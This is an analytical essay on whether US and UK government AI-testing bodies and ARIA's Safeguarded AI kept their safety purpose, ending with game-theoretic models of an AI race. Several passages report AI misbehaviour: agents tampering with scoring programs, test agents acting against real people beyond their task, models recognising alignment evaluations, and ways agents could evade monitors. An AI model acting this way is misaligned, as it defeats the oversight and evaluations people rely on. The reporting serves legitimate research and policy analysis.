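Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure against attackers who use AI. One section sets up a new way to test frontier models, but the order does not mention CAISI.

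Under that section, officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber-defence agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. They would use the results to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

Companies take part voluntarily. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners use the model to find and repair weaknesses in places such as banks and power grids. The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which could come well before the public one. Trump ruled out any compulsory licence or approval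 for new models.

Anthropic had already done something similar with its Mythos model, which it first gave only to selected organisations so that they could look for security flaws. The order extends that practice to the whole industry and gives the government access first.

The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14. The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. In the signed version the secretary is consulted through NIST's director, but the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security run the process. The NSA, which sat on the institute's taskforce in 2024, now consults NIST, the institute's parent body, among others.

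There are good reasons to use the NSA for this. It knows far more about hacking than a small civilian centre, and companies cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, and the NSA deals with both every day.

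That is also the main reason for concern, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and the same model could help with both. The order calls for rules on how the government uses the models companies share, but the public has not seen the framework that contains them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

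The threshold is also very narrow. A model could deceive its users, resist correction or help someone make a pathogen and still not count as a covered frontier model if it was mediocre at hacking. The centre's mission includes biological and chemical weapons, so the order leaves out even some dangers that security officials take seriously.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological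 weapons. The centre would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

Some administration officials disagreed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open results help other researchers, and that leading American companies had come to trust the centre's experts. He praised the DeepSeek evaluations for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI, with CAISI publishing "to the extent possible".

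Budd wanted America to stay ahead of China, and he valued the centre partly because it helped with that. He objected to secrecy because he thought it weakened the American side as well as the science. He also thought the NSA's director would decide when to share test results with developers and researchers, but the order allows sharing "as appropriate" without naming who decides.

The halt was not complete at first. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction. Officials apparently made an exception for a Chinese model. The assessment also included scores for the American models Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The centre had tested versions of those three with some safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so the companies were presumably still cooperating.

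After that, the centre seems to have stopped publishing reports. In August, members of Congress began asking why. In autumn, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the item under "News and Updates" on CAISI's home page.

By November the pause had lasted five months, with one known exception, for a rival's product. That pattern fits concern about competition, or about embarrassing American companies, at least as well as it fits concern about misuse. A short pause would be easy to defend, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to write attacks could help criminals, and officials setting up a new system needed time to decide what to classify. But the centre could have published overall scores without the methods, as it did for the American models in July.

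### The testing framework

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that officials had finished the voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them.

The government's first response was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, one of them Kratsios. Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer, told Marcus that terms known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

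The two sides reached an agreement in September. The national cyber director's office later refused to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Marcus describes the framework as a way of deciding which models companies can release. That description goes further than Trump's order, which forbids compulsory approval. But a company that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the NSA, and outsiders can't check how much pressure companies face under the framework. A lawsuit has so far produced mostly blank pages, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission released its reactor-accident papers in 1973 after critics threatened to sue.

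### Money, directors and the White House

The centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November. Congress had provided up to $10 million to set up the Safety Institute in 2024. AI models have since become much more capable and harder to test. A single Genesis Mission project, on nuclear reactors in Idaho, gets twice as much as the centre each year.

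The budget therefore suggests that neither administration gave the institute enough money for a demanding job. Britain spends about eight times as much on its own institute. The US budget gives no evidence of a cut or of a shift towards weapons.

CAISSI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. NIST's director has filled in since then. This gives CAISSI one small advantage, because Executive Order 14409 includes NIST's director, along with the NSA, in consultations over model testing. But the director also runs a large standards laboratory and has limited time for a small centre inside it.

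Other staff have left too, so the centre would struggle to take on anything ambitious, in safety or in defence. Outsiders don't know whether those who left studied malware or deception, so they can't tell from the departures which of the two fields the centre is moving towards.

The chain of command changed again in the autumn. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the new Super Intelligence Force and a report Trump had commissioned on risks.

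Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan experts in such posts. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The critics have the better argument for now, because the centre had little formal protection to begin with. Lutnick rewrote its mission by announcement, and the centre had no law of its own to prevent this, although some members of Congress have proposed one. An informal reporting line also makes interference harder to trace, because nobody will find a written order from the commerce secretary if a worrying result about an American model disappears. But there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

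### What remains on model behaviour and loss of control

CAISI still does some research on how models behave. Its research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. An agent asked to break into a test computer might instead search the web for a published solution, or tamper with the program that scores its work. Testers need to catch this to measure hacking ability accurately. Cheating is also behavior that developers did not intend, so the same research can help people who worry about losing control of AI.

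The hijacking tests are useful for safety too, but they measure whether an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. A model could escape human control without any attacker, and a perfect score on the hijacking tests would not rule that out. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards against misuse. It has no section on whether the model deceives its users, behaves differently when it notices it is being tested or resists being shut down.

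The part of Lutnick's mission statement closest to AI safety research is the search for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Safety researchers look for the same behavior in every model, including American ones. A method that found a hidden backdoor in a DeepSeek model would probably also help to find one in an American model, if the centre's staff had the time and permission to look.

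The mission's focus on "demonstrable" risks need not exclude loss of control either. The wording may have been meant to set aside dangers that seemed speculative in 2025. By September 2026 there were alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and Trump responded by asking companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration's testing centre could have checked whether they were doing it under its existing mission. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' promises.

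The US government may be doing more of this research in secret. CAISI's staff could be running classified tests of deception with the NSA or the Energy Department, so the lack of public results doesn't show that the government has given up on the subject. But even if such tests exist, researchers in places like Toronto or Oxford can't read the results as they once could.

### Which explanation fits?

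Some critics would call this drift towards a race, and the mission statement is their best evidence. Lutnick told the institute, which was founded on safety science, to track competition and help secure American dominance of standards. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. This lasting change of stated purpose meets part of the definition of drift.

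But there is no public sign that the centre builds stronger AI or helps anyone else build weapons with it. Measuring China's progress in AI is different from trying to surpass it. The NSA could use its early access to models for offensive work, but that would be a concern about the NSA rather than about a change in the centre's purpose.

The changes in 2025 mainly narrowed the institute's work. The renamed centre kept testing for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but lost its general duty to advance safety science and its explicit task on autonomy. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because three of the four subjects in Biden's memorandum were already security threats. Executive Order 14409 then limited the government's most important tests to cyber.

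The events of 2026 look more like displacement. The centre's written mission stayed the same, but officials gave a new group the leading role in testing frontier models, and that group also got the White House's attention. Neglect was part of it, since a government that badly wanted the centre for a race with China would probably have given it more than $10 million and found it a director. But neglect alone can't explain why officials dismissed a director within days or stopped a tiny office from publishing. They cared much more about what the centre might make public than about whether it had the means to do its work.

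The most charitable interpretation is that the centre adapted to survive. Trump had cancelled the executive order behind it, and his officials disliked much of what Biden had done on AI. The centre took a new name and published a few reports on DeepSeek, but it kept its agreements with companies and many of its methods. If its director had insisted on the old mission, the centre might have been closed. The new mission also won it a Republican defender in Budd, but five months after his letter of protest, the centre still had not resumed publishing evaluations of American models.

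## Have safety programmes outside the United States kept their purpose?

Britain's government removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, less than four months before the Trump administration did the same to the American institute. Ministers also dropped some of the institute's subjects and publicised its work with defence and intelligence bodies. But in December 2026 the British institute was still publishing research on how people could lose control of AI, and it had more money than before. The American government silenced its own testers after it started calling AI safety a security matter, but Britain's example suggests that a government can do one without the other.

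### The remit of 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 during a summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The department also called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". Politicians usually mention Sputnik when a rival country has pulled ahead, but the department was describing surprise at the technology itself.

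The institute was to test frontier models before and after their release. BusinessCloud reported that the tests would cover everything from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely. From the beginning, the institute's advisory board included national-security experts as well as computer scientists, because it took over the board of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

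The taskforce had also looked for ways to use AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that ministers kept both jobs in the science department and gave the institute only safety research and evaluations. The institute therefore started without a capability goal, which makes any later drift easier to spot.

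### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

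In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". That was hard to reconcile with the removal of bias, which had been part of the institute's remit at its launch. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other projects in his department would deal with bias, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The government had kept working on bias but moved it away from the team that tests frontier models before the public can use them.

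Kyle still treated loss of control as a concern. He wrote that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In a ministerial statement the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government promised to share the research with Britain's allies.

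Press coverage made the change sound larger than it was. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) called it a significant change in Britain's approach to safety, but its account of the institute's original aims begins with chemical and biological weapons. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. He was right about much of the testing, but he left out the work on bias and misinformation that the government had advertised in 2023.

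Two groups of critics feared different changes. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said the government seemed to be turning from safety to national security. He was worried that the programme's purpose was narrowing. AI Now, an American research group often critical of AI companies, thought ministers were turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, which would be closer to a drift toward capability goals.

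Birtwhistle was partly right, since the institute did drop bias and freedom of speech as subjects. But it still covers more than the security services' usual concerns. In October 2025 a minister in the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd, listed its main subjects as cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Howard Lutnick had removed autonomy from the American centre's list that June. AI Now's fear is harder to check, because it depends on what the defence ministry does with the institute's findings.

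### Ties to defence and intelligence

The institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. Kyle's letter describes scientists from the two bodies assessing what advanced AI can do in dual-use science. If they find that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, they can ask its developer to add safeguards. The ministry does not get a stronger model from the exercise, but neither the letter nor the press release limits how defence officials may use the results.

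The institute's other partners include the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of America's NSA. The NSA took over part of the American centre's work, but the most detailed public example of the British partnership is about making the institute's own tests safe.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that staff then paused the riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how they designed the tests.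 The cyber centre helped, and the institute had resumed most of its testing by October.

The episode was embarrassing, and an institute that was becoming a secret defence laboratory would have had every reason to keep quiet about it.

### A move to the centre of government

The institute began as part of the science department, which also housed the Sovereign AI Unit, a body that promotes Britain's AI industry. Kyle's 2025 press release announced the institute's new name and an agreement between that unit and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. One minister was therefore responsible for testing Anthropic's products and for persuading the company to help with economic growth. This commercial conflict of interest looked like a more immediate threat to the institute's independence than a race with China.

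In 2026 the British government separated the institute from the Sovereign AI Unit. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would join the office that serves the prime minister and cabinet, while the unit would go to a new business and science department. The split resembles Congress's 1974 decision to take reactor licensing away from the agency that was developing reactors. The British split is less complete, because ministers can undo it without a new law and the prime minister still wants both safety and growth.

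The AI Security Institute's mission statement has not shifted towards national advantage since the move. The institute says its mission is now to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. The statement refers to "governments" in the plural and does not mention a rival or a lead to protect.

Jade Leung, who was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Losing a technical leader who helped build the institute could slow its research, but it is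 not a sign that the institute's purpose has changed.

### Budget, staff and grants

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported having two dozen researchers a few months after its launch. It received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* shows that this was 12% of the £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 is half the institute's 2025 settlement.

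There has plainly been no displacement at the institute. But its share of the new security money is modest, because most of what HM Treasury listed under "AI Security" that October went to biological and cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice what the government is putting into it. Both companies, whose models the institute tests, will therefore be large donors to another part of the government's security programme.

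Some of the institute's grants have a security purpose too. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the fund as focused on areas critical to national security.

The Alignment Project, a larger fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, is plainly about safety. The institute launched it in July 2025, five months after being renamed, with £15 million from Britain and partners including Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. The decision to start paying mathematicians and computer scientists to work on alignment at that point suggests that the new name was not an instruction to study only criminals and hostile states.

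### What the institute published

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers many of the subjects Kyle had emphasised. It names cyber, chemistry and biology among the institute's research areas, but describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". It also covers universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The institute's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a huge improvement, but also says that the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried.

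The AI Security Institute's 2026 publications moved further from crime and weapons. In May the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In June it released RealityTest, which measures whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a person asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. This research is useful well beyond law enforcement, because a model that denies being an AI might appeal to ordinary companies that think customers prefer to talk to a person, as well as to fraudsters.

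On 2 December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a follow-up to *Loss of Oversight*. It studies whether people can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Companies often use a second AI model to do this. The second model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. The method works less well if the agent's reasoning leaves out what it is doing, or if the agent behaves better when it detects signs that it is being tested.

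While testing frontier models before release, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports, for example, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

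This research names a leading American company's model, reports unfavourable findings, and concerns a danger that can arise without a hostile state or criminal. The American centre no longer publishes work of this kind. Whatever classified work the institute also does, its publications show that it kept working on safety after it became a security institute.

### Burnham's call for human control

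The prime minister, Andy Burnham, publicly took up the institute's warnings on 30 November 2026. He told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a point where AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his response, an international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI.

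Burnham wants to conclude this "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. Under it, people would have to be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed those risks. His fourth point is that AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

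The AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham in a four-page letter the day before, and he asked for it to be published. The letter is on the government's website (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute's staff wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the same day, the institute published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. The primer is more cautious than Burnham about timing. It describes the speed of this automation as uncertain and gives reasons why progress might slow, but warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure new abilities and test safeguards.

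Burnham's speech is good evidence that a leader can want safety research for its own sake. Attackers who had probably used AI had just hit the work and pensions ministry, so he had an obvious reason to focus on security. He ordered a review of the government's cyber defences but made human control of AI his main subject. He also asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, so its safety researchers now have someone at the top of government asking directly for their work.

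His proposal was still mostly a request. He asked companies to be transparent and let the institute evaluate their models, and a compact covering most frontier developers would need the agreement of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported his view that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Such a bill could have written the institute's purpose into law. Without one, a successor who cared less about loss of control could change the institute's mission as easily as Kyle changed its name.

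### Why did Safeguarded AI change direction?

Britain also funds a more ambitious safety programme, Safeguarded AI, through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs risky research. ARIA set aside £59 million for it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI techniques can produce systems with verifiable safety guarantees. Yoshua Bengio was the programme's scientific director.

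The guarantees were to come from mathematical proofs. If engineers wanted an AI system to help run an electricity grid, they would first write a mathematical model of the grid and state the limits it must stay within, such as a range of voltages. The AI would then have to supply a proof that each plan it proposed would respect those limits in the model. A separate program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed. The engineers would have to trust their model of the grid instead of the AI, and an equally good model of a hospital or an economy would be far harder to write.

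ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's money, to a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning for this. ARIA's original call made the grant conditional on strong internal rules tying the nonprofit's decisions to the programme's mission of serving "humanity at large". Up to five teams received money to write full proposals. ARIA (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and expected the chosen team to work until the end of 2027.

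ARIA never chose an applicant to receive the £18 million. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's leader said the last four or five frontier models had changed the team's expectations, and that companies would probably soon produce most of the abilities the money was meant to buy. The leader thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When this came up in a conversation shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping straight away.

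ARIA kept the £18 million in the programme but moved it to the mathematical tools that engineers would use to write models and check proofs. The second reason for changing course in its revised plan is that a timely international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The team decided to concentrate instead on making society more resilient to AI.

Neither reason is a defence goal, and the cancelled work was the part of the programme closest to capability research. ARIA moved away from training models, whereas a project drifting towards a race would presumably do more of it. Rivalry between states may still have had an indirect influence by helping to prevent governments from agreeing on gatekeepers, though ARIA does not say so.

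Security is part of the programme's new work. Longterm Wiki, an online database, lists mathematically verified firewalls for critical infrastructure among the new aims, although it rates its own entry as only partly confirmed. Such a firewall would protect a power station from both a foreign intelligence service and an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control. The programme would become narrower if ARIA ended up funding only cyber defence, but better tools for mathematical proof have many other uses.

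Cancelling the grant had drawbacks, even if ARIA's technical reasoning was sound. Companies may well produce the missing abilities, but they are unlikely to accept the duties to humanity that ARIA wanted to impose on the nonprofit. ARIA also gave up a rare chance to see whether such duties could keep a publicly funded AI laboratory to its purpose.

### Other governments and the network of institutes

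Some other governments have kept using the word "safety" since Britain and the United States dropped it from the names of their AI institutes. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, and the British institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and evaluation methods with it. In June 2026, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on ensuring that advanced AI is developed safely. Canada's institute still supports alignment work through a fund it backs with Britain. These bodies are young, however, and agreements to cooperate are weaker evidence that they have kept their purpose than a record of published tests.

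The European Union has instead written safety requirements into law. Its AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act of 2024. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to comply, and lists loss of control as one of four risks they should assess, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A European commissioner could not drop safety from the office's duties simply by announcing it, although legislators can still weaken the law. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the office has no authority over the systems that most worry critics of an arms race.

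The countries' joint body dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including Japan, Canada, Britain and the United States, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name doesn't mention security either. Members whose governments disagree about both words can presumably still agree on how to measure a model. The neutral wording may have kept the United States in the group, but it also leaves members free to choose what they measure.

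### What the more successful programmes had

Britain is the most useful comparison with the United States, because each country founded a testing institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. All five signs of drift point to a smaller change in Britain.

| Sign | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Bias and free speech dropped, loss of control kept | Safety science and autonomy dropped, competition with China added |
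| Money | £240m in 2025, then £120m more | $10m a year |
| Published work | Continued through December 2026 | No known reports after July 2026 |
| Chain of command | Moved from the science department to the centre of government | Commerce Department, with informal reports to the White House |
| Staff | New team on crime; technical chief now vice-chair | No permanent director |

The British institute kept loss of control in its remit, had enough money to study it, and could publish what it found. Its intelligence partners helped it run tests but did not take over its decisions. It also survived two changes of prime minister, one of them between parties, whereas the American institute lost much of its mission at the first change of president. Safeguarded AI kept its purpose too, with a smaller budget and no comparable role for the intelligence services.

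The two institutes differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Funding may have protected the British researchers, or ministers may have funded them because they already valued the research. The American centre's troubles may have had more to do with Trump's dislike of Biden's policies than with any AI race.

Britain also has less of a national lead to protect. The frontier companies are mostly American, and Google owns the most important one in London, so a British official has less reason to hide a worrying result about a model. If this is the main explanation for the British record, that record is weak evidence of what a leading AI power would do with a public safety laboratory.

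In October 2026 the British government gave another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. If a company it has invested in builds a frontier model, the AI Security Institute will have to test the product of a company that the government partly owns.

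## Does a race with a rival state leave room for safety?

Britain has little lead in AI to protect, but an American or Chinese government would have to consider whether its caution might let the other country win. Theorists have studied this problem since at least 2013, mostly with simple mathematical games. In most of these games, a race reduces safety but doesn't eliminate it. The room left for safety depends mainly on how far ahead the leader is, how much each side fears the other's victory, and whether governments consider a disaster worse than a defeat.

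### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

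Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore cut corners to overtake whenever

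s − D > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > D/e.

The leader can afford a safety level of D/e, up to the maximum of 1. Anything more cautious would tempt the follower to overtake.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower could match the leader's score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. In the second row, it could still win with a safety level of just under 0.3. But it values a rival's success half as much as its own, so a 30% chance of its own success is worth no more to it than a 60% chance of the rival's, and it stays behind.

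Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster exactly as much as doubling the lead. A crash programme might change both. If it doubled America's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 but frightened China enough to double the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would stay at 40%.

### Why it can be dangerous to know the rival's position

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the chance is 33%. If each knows both, it rises to 42%.

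A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' is relying mostly on luck, so a small cut in precautions would only slightly improve its odds of winning and would add a risk of disaster if it won. When teams can see each other's strength, a small cut may decide the race, so a leader with a close rival gives up most of its safety. But if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength.

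By this logic, a chart of the gap between the best American and Chinese models, like the one in the American testing centre's report on GLM-5.2, could encourage both countries to cut corners on safety. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which reduces enmity between rivals. An inspector who confirms only that a country has no secret superintelligence project would reveal less than a ranking of its models, and might build more trust.

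### The assumptions behind the percentages

Nobody can measure a lead or enmity on the model's scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the teams also cannot stop or make a deal, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds.

The most important assumption is that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's safe victory, so a follower with an enmity of 1 has nothing to lose by risking disaster. If both teams valued a disaster at −1 instead of 0, the same steps would give the leader a safety level of 2D/e, twice the original level. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%.

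### Can a national lead buy time?

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for staying ahead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay. He thinks a two-month American lead over China would leave no margin for safety, because officials would rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development for fear of losing. If the lead were two years, they could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying six months to get more assurance or by moving much of their computing power from building stronger AI to making it controllable.

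He considers a treaty fanciful at that stage. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could win by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke an agreement could win outright. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

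The race model supports the first part of this argument, since a leader with a larger lead (D) can put more effort into safety. But America's lead looks small. The testing centre estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind, so a six-month delay would use up the whole lead. Aschenbrenner himself warned that Chinese spies could also erase the lead through theft unless American laboratories improved their security.

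The leader also has to want to use its lead for safety. In the model it always does, because once it is certain to win, its only remaining concern is avoiding disaster. A real government might prefer to use the time to build better weapons or extend its lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would treat a safety regime as an important goal. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. That is a little harsh, since the AI Action Plan called for research on controlling AI, but the administration has not said it would ever slow down to use the results.

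Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait quietly for America to win and then accept its terms. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, goes further and argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes one more likely.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two premises of the case for racing to argue that they undermine it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

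A Chinese government that understood all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid that risk:

- China might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then America would have no rival to race.
- America might hide the project, but it would be hard to conceal the buildings, the power use and the supply chains.
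- China might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that America would have no lead to spend on safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing the results, but if China can't keep pace that way, it has more reason to attack.

If the project survived, its builders would still have to control the AI they had made. AI gives a decisive military advantage only if it improves too quickly for anyone to catch up or intervene. Researchers would then have very little time to learn how to control a system that is assumed to be able to defeat any army. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, although the project was meant to protect democracy.

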